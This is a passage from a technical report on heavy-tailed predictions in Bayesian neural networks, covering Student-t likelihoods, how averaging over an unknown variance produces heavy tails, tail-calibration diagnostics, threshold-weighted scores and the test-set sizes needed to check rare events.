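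The two approaches can be combined. Temperature scaling works on the averaged probabilities of a Bayesian network, and a conformal score can divide each error by the network's predicted standard deviation. With this score, the 90 percent interval in the toy case is still about 1.6 wide at x = 1, but at x = 6 it runs from about 0.3 to 9.7 and contains most outcomes under any of the three settings. The held-out examples determine only the multiplier, about 1.6 standard deviations. The standard deviation at x = 6 comes from the prior and the likelihood, and it has not been checked against held-out outcomes near x = 6.

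## How do Gaussian and heavy-tailed predictions differ?

Two predictions can have the same mean and standard deviation, yet one can assign over 50 times as much probability as the other to outcomes more than four standard deviations from the mean. In regression, the main alternative to the Gaussian is the Student-t distribution, which has an extra parameter that controls how heavy its tails are.

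### The Student-t distribution

A Student-t distribution with centre $\mu$, scale $\tau$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom has the density

$$p(y) = \frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)\sqrt{\nu\pi}\,\tau}\left(1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu\tau^2}\right)^{-\frac{\nu+1}{2}}$$

The fraction in front, where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, only makes the total probability 1. Far from the centre, the density roughly follows a power law, $|y-\mu|^{-(\nu+1)}$. With 5 degrees of freedom, doubling a large distance from the centre divides the density by about 64, whereas moving from 4 to 8 standard deviations divides a Gaussian density by about 26 billion. Fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails, and as $\nu$ grows the distribution approaches a Gaussian.

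The variance is $\tau^2\nu/(\nu-2)$ when $\nu$ is above 2 and is not finite otherwise, so the scale $\tau$ is not the standard deviation. *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2021) writes the distribution in terms of its scale, while *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes* (Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani, 2014) uses its covariance, so the same numbers can describe different distributions.

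"Heavy-tailed" has a stricter meaning in probability theory than in most papers on neural networks. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) gives the usual definition, in which a right tail is heavy if $\mathbb{E}(e^{tX})$ is infinite for every positive $t$. The probability of exceeding a threshold then falls more slowly than any exponential function of the threshold. The Student-t and the log-normal both meet this definition, although the log-normal's tail falls faster than any power law. The Laplace and logistic distributions do not meet it because their tails fall exponentially. They still count as heavy-tailed in the looser sense because their tails fall more slowly than a Gaussian's. Hsia, Heyen and colleagues (2026), for example, list Laplace noise as heavy-tailed in *Rethinking Likelihood Distributions*.

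### Equal variance, different tails

The fairest comparison gives both distributions the same variance. A Student-t with mean 0, 5 degrees of freedom and scale $\sqrt{3/5} \approx 0.775$ has a standard deviation of 1, the same as a standard Gaussian. The probability of an outcome more than 4 units from the mean is about 0.00006 for the Gaussian and 0.0036 for the Student-t. If a machine fails at such outcomes, the Gaussian predicts one failure in about 16,000 runs and the Student-t predicts one in 280.

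One might expect the Student-t to have wider prediction intervals too, but this depends on the level.

| Central interval | Gaussian half-width | Student-t half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 90 percent | 1.64 | 1.56 |
| 95 percent | 1.96 | 1.99 |
| 99 percent | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| 99.9 percent | 3.29 | 5.32 |

The Student-t has the narrower interval at every level below about 94 percent. Since the variances are equal, the Student-t must have more probability near the centre to offset the extra probability in its far tails. Its density is higher than the Gaussian's within about 0.7 units of the mean and beyond about 2.5 units, and lower in between.

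A user who switches from this Gaussian to this Student-t therefore becomes more confident about ordinary outcomes and less confident about extreme ones. If one keeps the scale fixed instead of the variance, heavy tails make every interval wider. With $\tau = 1$, the Student-t has a standard deviation of 1.29 and a 90 percent half-width of 2.02, but then it differs from the standard Gaussian in width as well as in shape.

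The Student-t is heavy-tailed in the strict sense and the Laplace only in the loose sense, but their tail probabilities differ substantially only far from the mean. A Laplace distribution with variance 1 gives outcomes beyond 4 units a probability of 0.0035, almost the same as the Student-t. Beyond 10 units, the Laplace probability is 0.0000007 and the Student-t probability is 0.00005, about 70 times as large.

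Hsia and colleagues trained Bayesian networks by variational inference with either a Gaussian likelihood or a Student-t likelihood with 5 degrees of freedom and matched variance. In an example forecast of German electricity demand, the Student-t network had narrower intervals than the Gaussian one. On that dataset and one about a power plant, the Student-t likelihood gave significantly better CRPS for 17 of 18 network shapes, but the choice of likelihood did not visibly affect the calibration plots.

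However, these experiments do not isolate the effect of heavy-tailed noise, because the researchers set the scale of the likelihood from the spread of the network's outputs over repeated samples of the weights instead of estimating a separate noise level. Their formula for the scale also fails at 2 degrees of freedom, where it gives zero plus a tiny constant. This failure, rather than any harm from very heavy tails, probably explains the very poor CRPS they report for that setting (4.54, compared with 0.14 at 5 degrees of freedom).

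### Four places for heavy tails

Four distributions in a Bayesian neural network can have heavy tails: the prior over weights, the prior over functions, the likelihood and the predictive distribution.

The architecture determines how the tails of the prior over weights affect those of the prior over functions. Even Gaussian weights can produce a heavy-tailed output. A standard measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by the squared variance, which is 3 for every Gaussian and 9 for a Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, studied networks with Gaussian weights whose hidden units output zero when their input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. With $L$ layers of weights and $m$ units in each hidden layer, the kurtosis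 of an output before training is

$$3\left(\frac{m+5}{m}\right)^{L-1}$$

One hidden layer of five units gives a kurtosis of 6. With 1,000 units it is 3.015, which is nearly Gaussian.

Training can remove heavy tails from the prior. Consider a model with two inputs and two weights, $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \text{noise}$, where the noise is Gaussian with known variance and each weight has an independent Student-t prior. Suppose $x_2$ was zero in all the training data. The posterior for $w_1$ is its prior multiplied by a Gaussian factor from the data, which makes the tails fall about as fast as a Gaussian's. The data contain no information about $w_2$, so its posterior is the same as its prior. Predictions at $x_2 = 0$ therefore have nearly Gaussian tails, but predictions at $x_2 = 10$ also depend on $w_2$ and have the power-law tails of its prior. The weights of a real network interact, so they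 rarely separate this cleanly into those the data constrain and those they do not.

A heavy-tailed likelihood affects the prediction more directly. The predictive distribution averages the likelihood over the posterior, and an average of positive densities cannot fall faster than the heaviest-tailed density in it. If the likelihood is a Student-t with fixed degrees of freedom, the prediction has power-law tails at every input, however much training data there is.

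The likelihood also changes the posterior. Under a Gaussian likelihood, an observation pulls on the fitted mean in proportion to its distance $r$ from that mean. Under a Student-t likelihood, the pull is proportional to $r/(\nu\tau^2 + r^2)$, which peaks at $r = \sqrt{\nu}\,\tau$ and then declines. A single outlier therefore has less influence on the fit and on the estimated noise level, and the prediction can be narrower in its centre.

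The remaining possibility is that a Gaussian likelihood gives a heavy-tailed prediction. This happens when its variance is uncertain.

### Averaging over an unknown variance

Suppose an outcome is Gaussian with a known mean $\mu$ and an unknown variance $v$. A convenient distribution for $v$ is the inverse-gamma, whose density is proportional to $v^{-a-1}e^{-b/v}$ for positive constants $a$ and $b$. It allows occasional large variances. To predict $y$, one averages the Gaussian density over $v$:

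$$p(y) \propto \int_0^\infty \underbrace{v^{-1/2}e^{-(y-\mu)^2/2v}}_{\text{Gaussian}}\;\underbrace{v^{-a-1}e^{-b/v}}_{\text{inverse-gamma}}\,dv$$

Collecting the powers of $v$ and the exponents gives

$$p(y) \propto \int_0^\infty v^{-(a+1/2)-1}\,e^{-\left(b + (y-\mu)^2/2\right)/v}\,dv$$

The integrand has the form of another inverse-gamma density, with $a + \tfrac12$ in place of $a$ and $b + (y-\mu)^2/2$ in place of $b$. The integral of such a function is known, and as a function of $y$ it is

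$$p(y) \propto \left(b + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2}\right)^{-(a+1/2)} \propto \left(1 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2b}\right)^{-\frac{2a+1}{2}}$$

This is a Student-t density with $\nu = 2a$ degrees of freedom and squared scale $\tau^2 = b/a$. Every Gaussian in the average has thin tails, but outcomes far from the mean are more likely under those with large variances. The power-law tails come from the small probability of very large variances.

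If the mean is also unknown, it can have a Gaussian prior with variance $v/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ acts as a count of earlier observations. The joint prior on the mean and variance is then normal-inverse-gamma. For a fixed $v$, the next outcome is still Gaussian, but uncertainty about the mean raises its variance from $v$ to $v(1 + 1/\kappa)$. Averaging over $v$ gives a Student-t with the same $2a$ degrees of freedom and a squared scale of $(b/a)(1 + 1/\kappa)$. In this model, the heavier tails come from uncertainty about the variance, while uncertainty about the mean only widens the prediction.

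### Five observations

*Conjugate Bayesian analysis of the Gaussian distribution* (Murphy, 2007) derives how data update this prior. Each new observation raises $\kappa$ by one and $a$ by one half, which adds one degree of freedom. With a flat reference prior, which carries no information about the mean or variance, the prediction after $n$ observations is a Student-t with $n - 1$ degrees of freedom. It is centred on the sample mean $\bar{y}$ and has a squared scale of $s^2(1 + 1/n)$, where $s$ is the sample standard deviation computed with $n - 1$ in the denominator.

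Take the five observations 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 10 and $s$ is about 1.58. A Student-t with 4 degrees of freedom has 95 percent of its probability within 2.776 scale units of the centre, so the 95 percent interval for the sixth observation is

$$\bar{y} \pm 2.776 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac15} \times s \approx \bar{y} \pm 3.04\,s$$

which runs from about 5.2 to 14.8. A plug-in Gaussian, which treats the sample mean and standard deviation as if they were the true ones, uses 1.96 instead of 3.04, and its interval runs from 6.9 to 13.1. Most of the difference comes from the unknown variance, which multiplies the width by about 1.42. The unknown mean multiplies it by only 1.10.

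If one repeatedly draws five values and then a sixth from any Gaussian, the Student-t interval covers the sixth value 95 percent of the time, while the plug-in interval covers it only about 85 percent. Estimating the variance by maximum likelihood, which divides by $n$ instead of $n - 1$, lowers the plug-in interval's coverage to about 82 percent. The plug-in Gaussian is overconfident here even though the data are Gaussian. Its errors are worse in the tails, where outcomes with a predicted frequency of once in 1,000 draws occur about once in 25.

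The problem shrinks quickly with more data.

| Observations | Half-width of the Student-t 95 percent interval, in units of $s$ | Coverage of the plug-in 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.04 | 85.2 percent |
| 20 | 2.14 | 92.9 percent |
| 100 | 1.99 | 94.6 percent |

### Tails far from the data

These observations had no inputs. In Bayesian linear regression, which does have inputs, predictions under a normal-inverse-gamma prior do not change from nearly Gaussian close to the training data to heavier-tailed further away. One might hope they would, since less is known far from the data.

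The model predicts $y$ as $x^\top\beta$ plus Gaussian noise of unknown variance $v$, where $\beta$ is a vector of weights. The variance has an inverse-gamma prior with parameters $a_0$ and $b_0$. Given $v$, the weights have a Gaussian prior with covariance $v\Lambda_0^{-1}$. As *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) sets out, the prediction at a new input $x$ after $n$ training points is a Student-t with

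$$\nu = 2a_0 + n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau^2 = \frac{b_n}{a_n}\left(1 + x^\top\Lambda_n^{-1}x\right)$$

Here $a_n = a_0 + n/2$, and $b_n$ is $b_0$ plus a term that measures how badly the model fits the data. The matrix $\Lambda_n = \Lambda_0 + X^\top X$ combines the prior with the training inputs, which are the rows of $X$. The new input $x$ affects the scale but not the degrees of freedom.

For example, suppose there are two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $a_0 = 1$ and $\Lambda_0$ equal to the identity matrix. Every training point has $x_1 = 1$ or $-1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The table compares a familiar input, (1, 0), with an unfamiliar one, (1, 10), and gives the scale in units of the estimated noise level $\sqrt{b_n/a_n}$.

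| Training points | Input | Degrees of freedom | Scale | Probability beyond 5 scale units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | (1, 0) | 7 | 1.08 | 0.0016 |
| 5 | (1, 10) | 7 | 10.06 | 0.0016 |
| 5,000 | (1, 0) | 5,002 | 1.00 | 0.0000006 |
| 5,000 | (1, 10) | 5,002 | 10.05 | 0.0000006 |

Moving to the unfamiliar input makes the prediction about ten times as wide but leaves its shape unchanged. Adding training points makes the tails lighter at both inputs, even though none of them contains information about the effect of $x_2$. With 5,000 points, the prediction at (1, 10) is still wide but almost exactly Gaussian.

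This is because heavy tails in this model come only from uncertainty about $v$, which is the same for all inputs, so a training point anywhere helps to determine it. Student-t processes, the counterpart for whole functions, behave the same way. Shah and colleagues show that each observation adds one degree of freedom and that the prediction tends to that of a Gaussian process. If the noise variance is known from the start, the prediction has no heavy tails. For example, *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) derives a Gaussian prediction for a network with Gaussian noise of known variance and a Gaussian prior on its last-layer weights, the only uncertain ones.

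The degrees of freedom also depend on the number of data points when a neural network supplies the inputs to the regression. Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018), in *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, tested Neural Linear, which trains a network in the ordinary way and then runs this Bayesian regression on the outputs of its last hidden layer. In their version, $a$ also grows by one half per observation. The features the network computes for an unfamiliar input can affect the width of the prediction, but not its degrees of freedom. If those features are the same as a familiar input's, the width is also the same.

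This result depends on the prior, which ties the variance of the weights to the variance of the noise. If the weight on $x_2$ instead has its own unknown variance with an independent inverse-gamma distribution, averaging over that variance gives the weight a Student-t prior, as in the earlier example with two weights. Data with $x_2 = 0$ cannot change that distribution, so the prediction at (1, 10) keeps its power-law tails after 5,000 points or any other number. To get heavier tails far from the data, the modeller has to put heavy-tailed uncertainty into something the training data do not determine.

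### Averages of networks with different variances

Many networks output a variance as well as a mean for each input. Different weight settings can then disagree about the variance at a particular $x$, and averaging over them can make the prediction heavier-tailed in the loose sense. If all the settings predict the same mean but have different variances $\sigma_w^2$, the kurtosis of the average is

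$$3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_w(\sigma_w^4)}{\big(\mathbb{E}_w(\sigma_w^2)\big)^2} = 3\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}_w(\sigma_w^2)}{\big(\mathbb{E}_w(\sigma_w^2)\big)^2}\right)$$

where the expectations run over the posterior. This exceeds 3 whenever the variances differ. For example, if two equally probable settings have standard deviations of 1 and 3, the average has a variance of 5 and a kurtosis of 4.92. It gives outcomes beyond four of its own standard deviations a probability of 0.0014, about 23 times as much as a Gaussian does. The tails are not a power law, because far enough out they fall like those of the wider Gaussian. An average of finitely many Gaussians can never have power-law tails, and the inverse-gamma average has them only because it includes arbitrarily large variances.

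The effect may be small in practice. *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023) tested several methods on a toy regression problem with heavy-tailed noise. At a training input, the predictions of dropout and of an ordinary deep ensemble had a kurtosis close to the Gaussian value. Mixture density networks, in which a single network outputs several Gaussians, reproduced the heavy tails. So did the paper's own method, an ensemble in which each network supplies one Gaussian and the mixture weights are learned. The ordinary ensemble's low kurtosis is consistent with the formula if its members all learned roughly the same variance from the same data. Differences between the members' variances reflect uncertainty about the noise level, and they cannot replace a likelihood with the right shape.

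Disagreement about the mean can instead lower kurtosis. In the toy case from the start of the report, the three weight settings have the same variance but predict means of 1, 5 and 9 at x = 6. The average of their predictive distributions has a kurtosis of about 2.1, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

Replacing such an average with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance can therefore make the tails too light or too heavy. For the two settings with standard deviations of 1 and 3, the replacement lowers the probability beyond four standard deviations from 0.0014 to 0.00006. In the toy case at x = 6, it raises the probability of an outcome above 14 from practically zero to about 0.0009. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, used the single Gaussian because it simplifies the calculation of quantiles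 and probabilities, and *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) uses it for ensembles that model interactions between atoms.

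## How can one tell whether the tails of a prediction are calibrated?

Predictions can pass the usual calibration checks even when their tails are badly wrong, because those checks average over all test cases, few of which have extreme outcomes. Checking the tails requires measures restricted to extreme outcomes and far more data.

### Why the usual measures miss the tails

Take again the Gaussian and the Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose the outcome is 6.

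| Score at an outcome of 6 | Gaussian | Student-t |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 18.92 | 8.41 |
| CRPS | 5.44 | 5.46 |

The density at the outcome is about 37,000 times higher under the Student-t than under the Gaussian, so the two differ greatly in log loss but hardly at all in CRPS. The Gaussian has a slightly better CRPS because its samples lie a little further apart on average.

Miscalibrated tails are even harder to detect from scores averaged over many cases. If the outcomes come from the Student-t, predicting the Gaussian raises the expected CRPS from 0.536 to 0.538. About 97 percent of that increase comes from the region within two standard deviations of the mean, where the two curves also differ in shape. Expected log loss rises by 0.047, but part of the increase comes from outcomes that a test set may not contain. An outcome above 6 or below −6 occurs about once in 1,700 cases, so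 a test set of 500 has a 75 percent chance of containing none.

A coverage plot would also look fine, because the Gaussian's 95 percent interval covers 94.8 percent of the Student-t outcomes even though the Gaussian has far lighter tails. Some papers report "tail" calibration at levels too moderate to detect this difference. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of large pretrained forecasting models, checks the 10 and 90 percent quantiles of each prediction and recommends that future work extend to the 0.1 and 99.9 percent quantiles.

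### Occurrence and severity

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, split the problem in two. For a high threshold $t$, a forecaster should predict how often outcomes exceed $t$ (occurrence) and how far they exceed it when they do (severity). Let $F$ be the predictive cumulative distribution function. For an outcome $y$ above the threshold, the excess PIT is its position within the predicted upper tail:

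$$z_t = \frac{F(y) - F(t)}{1 - F(t)}$$

A forecast is tail calibrated if, as $t$ approaches the highest possible outcome,

$$\frac{P(Y > t)}{\mathbb{E}\big(1 - F(t)\big)} \to 1 \quad \text{(occurrence)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(z_t \le u \mid Y > t) \to u \quad \text{(severity)}$$

for every $u$ between 0 and 1. Nobody can observe the limit, so in practice one checks a few high thresholds.

Each condition has its own plot. The occurrence plot shows the number of exceedances divided by the sum of the predicted exceedance probabilities, at a range of thresholds. A ratio above 1 means the forecasts underestimate how often the threshold is exceeded. The severity plot compares the excess PIT values $z_t$ with a uniform distribution. If too many of them are close to 1, the predicted tail is too light. A combined plot shows the number of exceedances with $z_t \le u$ divided by the same sum of probabilities,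 for $u$ from 0 to 1. If the tail is calibrated, this curve should follow the diagonal.

When a Gaussian is used to predict Student-t outcomes, the problem is already visible in the severity plot at a threshold of 2, where nearly 30 percent of the exceedances fall in the top tenth of the predicted tail. The occurrence ratio at that threshold looks acceptable, at 1.08, but it rises to 4.3 at a threshold of 3 and to 56 at 4.

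A forecast can be calibrated overall but not in the tail. In an example by Allen and colleagues, the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster tosses a coin to predict either a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 or one from 0 to 2. The first forecast spreads the PIT values evenly over the upper half of the scale and the second over the lower half, so together they are uniform. Outcomes exceed a threshold of 0.9 in 10 percent of cases, but the two forecasts give this a probability of 5 and 55 percent, which averages 30 percent. The occurrence ratio is therefore 10/30, or one third, and it falls to zero as the threshold approaches 1.

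A forecast can also be tail calibrated but useless for ordinary cases. Another of their forecasters has exactly the right distribution above 5, where 4 percent of outcomes fall, but gives no probability to outcomes below 1, where 59 percent fall.

### Heavy tails in the pool of outcomes

Both conditions pool all test cases, and a pool can have heavier tails than any of the distributions in it. Suppose each outcome is exponential, with a rate that varies from case to case according to a gamma distribution. The pooled outcomes then have a power-law tail. A forecaster who knows the rate predicts an exponential each time, and one who doesn't know it always predicts the power law. Allen and colleagues show that both forecasters are tail calibrated. So heavy-tailed pooled outcomes do not prove that the predictive distribution at each input should be heavy-tailed, because a network that predicts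 the right width for each input may need only light tails.

To distinguish the two forecasters, they sorted the cases into three groups by rate and repeated the check in each group, and only the informed forecaster passed. For a neural network, one could group the cases by input, but each group would then contain fewer extreme outcomes. *Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) avoids fixed groups by estimating how the distribution of PIT values changes with the input.

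### A test on rainfall

Allen and colleagues applied their plots to 81,548 one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 European weather stations. They compared a weather model's raw output, 51 simulated outcomes per forecast, with statistical corrections that turn these outcomes into a smooth distribution. One correction used a logistic distribution, and another used a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have power-law tails.

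Both corrections did well on the standard checks. Their PIT values were close to uniform, and the logistic version's CRPS was about 1 percent better. Above 10 millimetres of rain, however, the logistic tails were clearly too light. The logistic distribution is heavy-tailed in the loose sense used in the neural-network literature, so a predictive distribution with that label can still have tails too light for the data.

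The extreme value version did much better, but it did not pass every formal test. At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, its p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence. These tests assume independent cases, which is doubtful for neighbouring stations on the same rainy day. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) has since used the same two conditions to evaluate AI weather models.

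### Why no score can identify the tail

One might hope to find a scoring rule that rewards the right tail automatically. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that none exists. Let $G$ be the true distribution and $F$ one with a heavier tail, and mix a little of $F$ into $G$:

$$F_\lambda = \lambda F + (1-\lambda)G$$

However small $\lambda$ is, sufficiently far out, the tail of $F_\lambda$ is essentially $\lambda$ times the tail of $F$, so if $F$ has a power-law tail, $F_\lambda$ has one with the same exponent.

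Write $S(P, Q)$ for the expected score of prediction $P$ when outcomes come from $Q$, with lower scores better. Outcomes from $F_\lambda$ come from $F$ with probability $\lambda$ and from $G$ otherwise, so

$$(1-\lambda)\,S(F_\lambda, G) = S(F_\lambda, F_\lambda) - \lambda\, S(F_\lambda, F)$$

Under a proper score no prediction beats the truth, so $S(F_\lambda, F_\lambda) \le S(G, F_\lambda)$ and $S(F_\lambda, F) \ge S(F, F)$. Substituting both and rearranging gives

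$$0 \le S(F_\lambda, G) - S(G, G) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(S(G, F) - S(F, F)\big)$$

If the expected scores are finite, the right-hand side goes to zero as $\lambda$ shrinks. A prediction with the wrong tail can therefore have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

For example, let $G$ be the standard Gaussian, $F$ the Student-t above, and $\lambda = 0.001$. The mixture gives outcomes beyond 6 almost 300 times the probability that the Gaussian does. If the outcomes are Gaussian, predicting the mixture raises the expected log loss by at most about 0.001. If they come from the mixture, predicting the Gaussian raises it by less than 0.00005, even though this is the more dangerous mistake. Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules at once does not solve this problem.

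The theorem is about the limiting behaviour of the tail, such as the exponent of a power law. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often want something less extreme, such as a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, and that scores are better suited to evaluating these.

### Threshold-weighted scores

A tempting shortcut is to score only the cases in which something extreme happened. This rewards forecasters who predict disaster every day, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. Threshold-weighted scores avoid it by keeping every case but ignoring differences between outcomes below the threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

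$$\mathrm{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int_t^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

The corresponding version of log loss, the censored likelihood score, is the usual $-\log p(y)$ if the outcome exceeds $t$ and $-\log F(t)$ if it does not. Both scores are proper, so they can fairly compare forecasts of what happens above $t$. They are not strictly proper, because forecasts that differ only below $t$ receive the same score.

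Weighting removes the influence of the centre, but the differences in score remain small. In the Student-t example with a threshold of 3, the Gaussian predicts less than a quarter of the exceedances, yet its expected twCRPS is only about 0.2 percent worse than that of the true distribution. This is because the score squares errors in probability, which are already small when the probabilities are tiny. The censored likelihood score responds more strongly to these errors, but a few extreme outcomes then determine the result of the comparison.

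### Training for the tails

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) asked whether a different training objective could improve tail calibration. They predicted wind speeds 72 hours ahead at 124 weather stations, using the UK Met Office's forecasts as inputs. The training data ran from April 2019 to December 2020, and the test data from January 2021 to March 2022. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the top 2.5 percent, as extreme.

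The researchers used a linear model and a neural network that each predicted a Gaussian cut off at zero, and a generative network that produced 250 samples without assuming a shape for the distribution. None of the models averaged over a posterior, so the results concern the predictive distributions of single weight settings. The researchers trained each model on CRPS alone, and then again with either twCRPS or a tail penalty added, each multiplied by 5. The tail penalty measures how far a combined occurrence and severity curve lies from the diagonal.

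The table gives the change relative to training on CRPS alone. Positive numbers are improvements, and the results for the two networks are averages over 100 training runs.

| Model | Addition | CRPS | Overall calibration | Tail calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | −4.8% | −187% | +65% |
| Linear | twCRPS | −0.1% | −14% | +45% |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | −0.1% | −16% | +2% |
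| Neural network | twCRPS | −0.1% | +10% | +49% |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | −1.0% | −42% | +57% |
| Generative network | twCRPS | −0.2% | +1% | +49% |

The tail penalty made common outcomes less well calibrated in every model. The 187 percent increase in the linear model's overall error looks worse than it is because that error was small to begin with, and in absolute terms calibration improved more in the tail than it worsened elsewhere. Some worsening is hard to avoid with a cut-off Gaussian, which has only a location and a scale. The main way to put more probability above 12.5 is to shift or widen the whole prediction, and the penalised forecasts were slightly too wide. Adding twCRPS gave a better trade-off here, removing almost half of the tail error with very little loss of calibration elsewhere.

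In theory, CRPS and the penalty do not conflict if the model can represent the true distribution, because that distribution minimises both. In practice, all 100 generative networks trained on CRPS alone had miscalibrated tails, even though their predictive distributions could take flexible shapes.

The 100 repeated runs of the ordinary neural network differed only in their random starting weights and the randomness of training. Their CRPS and PIT plots were nearly the same, but some had reasonably calibrated tails and others were far off. Both additions greatly reduced this variation, even though the tail penalty barely improved the networks' average tail calibration. If two methods are trained only once each, a difference between their tails may therefore be due to chance.

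*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (Shahroudi and Kull, 2026) describes a way to correct a model's predictions when the model can't be retrained. The method uses held-out outcomes to adjust the probability of exceeding a chosen threshold and to reshape the prediction above it. On eight small and medium-sized regression datasets, it lowered the average tail error of a CRPS-trained network from 17.4 to 13.6 percentage points. Ordinary recalibration of the whole distribution lowered the tail error to 16.5 points but gave better overall calibration. In simulations with very few outcomes above the threshold, the correction could make calibration worse when it was not shrunk towards no change.

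### Checking a Gaussian against a Student-t regression

A posterior predictive check simulates new datasets from a fitted model and compares them with the observed one, whereas the methods so far evaluate predictions on new outcomes. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (Frazier and Wang, 2026) applied such a check to linear regressions fitted to data from a trial of 2,139 HIV patients. The regressions predicted each patient's count of CD4 immune cells after about 20 weeks, using either a Gaussian likelihood or a Student-t likelihood with 5 degrees of freedom.

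They measured the overall spread with a sum of squared standardised errors and the tails with the 99.5 percent quantile of the absolute errors. They simulated 100 datasets from each model and recorded where each observed statistic fell among the simulated ones. A p-value near zero means the model almost never produces data like those observed.

| Model | p-value for spread | p-value for tail |
|---|---|---|
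| Gaussian | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Student-t | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Student-t, standard Bayesian posterior | 0.75 | 0.51 |

The Gaussian model reproduced the spread but not the tail. The average gap between the observed and simulated quantiles was 14 times its standard deviation, which leaves little doubt about the failure. The paper reports a p-value under 0.0001, but this is too precise, because 100 simulations cannot resolve a p-value below about 0.01.

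What such a check can detect depends on the statistic it uses. When Frazier and Wang fitted Gaussians to skewed data from a gamma distribution, a check on the variance never rejected the model, while a check on the skewness rejected it at least 99 percent of the time.

The HIV result is good evidence for a heavy-tailed likelihood over a Gaussian one with constant variance. It does not rule out a Gaussian whose variance differs between patients, because the pooled errors would then also have heavy tails. The check reused the data that the models were fitted to, and only about 11 patients lie beyond a 99.5 percent quantile. It tests one-in-200 events among patients like those in the trial.

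### How many test cases does a rare event need?

Landsgesell and colleagues warn that evaluating rare events can take large samples even with suitable scores. Suppose a network gives some event a probability of 1 in 1,000 in every test case. If that probability is correct, $n$ independent cases contain about $n/1000$ events, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{n/1000}$. The number of cases needed depends on the size of the error one wants to detect. For the first two rows, the test has at most a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and at least an 80 percent chance of detecting the error.

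| Aim | Test cases |
|---|---|
| Detect that the event is really ten times as frequent | about 500 |
| Detect that it is really twice as frequent | about 10,000 |
| Rule out a frequency above 1 in 1,000, having seen no events (95 percent confidence) | about 3,000 |
| Estimate its frequency to within 20 percent (95 percent confidence) | about 96,000 |

Severity is harder to check because only the exceedances provide information about it. With $m$ independent exceedances, a standard inequality that Shahroudi and Kull use guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the observed distribution of excess PIT values is within $\sqrt{\ln(40)/(2m)}$ of the true one everywhere. Getting within 0.1 takes about 184 exceedances, or about 184,000 cases if the threshold is exceeded once in 1,000 cases. More exceedances and cases are needed when events come in clusters, such as when a storm hits many stations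 at once.

Many benchmarks are far too small to test whether the tails are calibrated. Shahroudi and Kull tested on a tenth of each dataset. The yacht dataset, a common test of Bayesian neural networks, has 308 rows, which leaves 31 test cases and only about three above the 90th percentile. The protein dataset has 45,730 rows, which leaves about 4,600 test cases and four or five 1-in-1,000 events. A better log loss on such data may come from a better centre or noise level, or from two or three outliers. One can check a lower threshold and assume that the tail keeps its shape further out, but the data support that assumption only up to the largest outcomes observed.

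Tail calibration on OOD inputs has to be tested with outcomes for those inputs, because extreme outcomes among familiar inputs reveal little about the tails elsewhere. In the toy case, a million test outcomes at x = 1 would determine the noise distribution almost exactly but would not test the three bumps at x = 6. To detect a twofold error in the probability of a 1-in-1,000 event there, a user needs about 10,000 labelled outcomes near x = 6. Many OOD test sets have no labels, or contain inputs for which no label is right, such as the shoe among the digits. These test sets can show whether predictions become wider or less confident, but measuring the occurrence or severity of extreme outcomes requires the outcomes themselves.

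## What tails does a prior over weights give to a network's outputs?

Where no outcomes exist to check the tails of a prediction, the tails come from the modeller's assumptions, including the prior over weights. Before training, one network can have nearly Gaussian outputs and another can have outputs with power-law tails, even if every weight in both has the same heavy-tailed distribution. The output tails depend on whether the weights are independent, whether their variance is finite, and how wide the network is. Until training data are introduced, "tails" here means the tails of the prior over functions.

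### Independent weights with finite variance

Consider a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units. Unit $j$ outputs $h_j(x)$, which is random because the weights leading into it are random, and the network multiplies this by an output weight $v_j$ and adds up the results:

$$f_n(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{j=1}^n v_j\,h_j(x)$$

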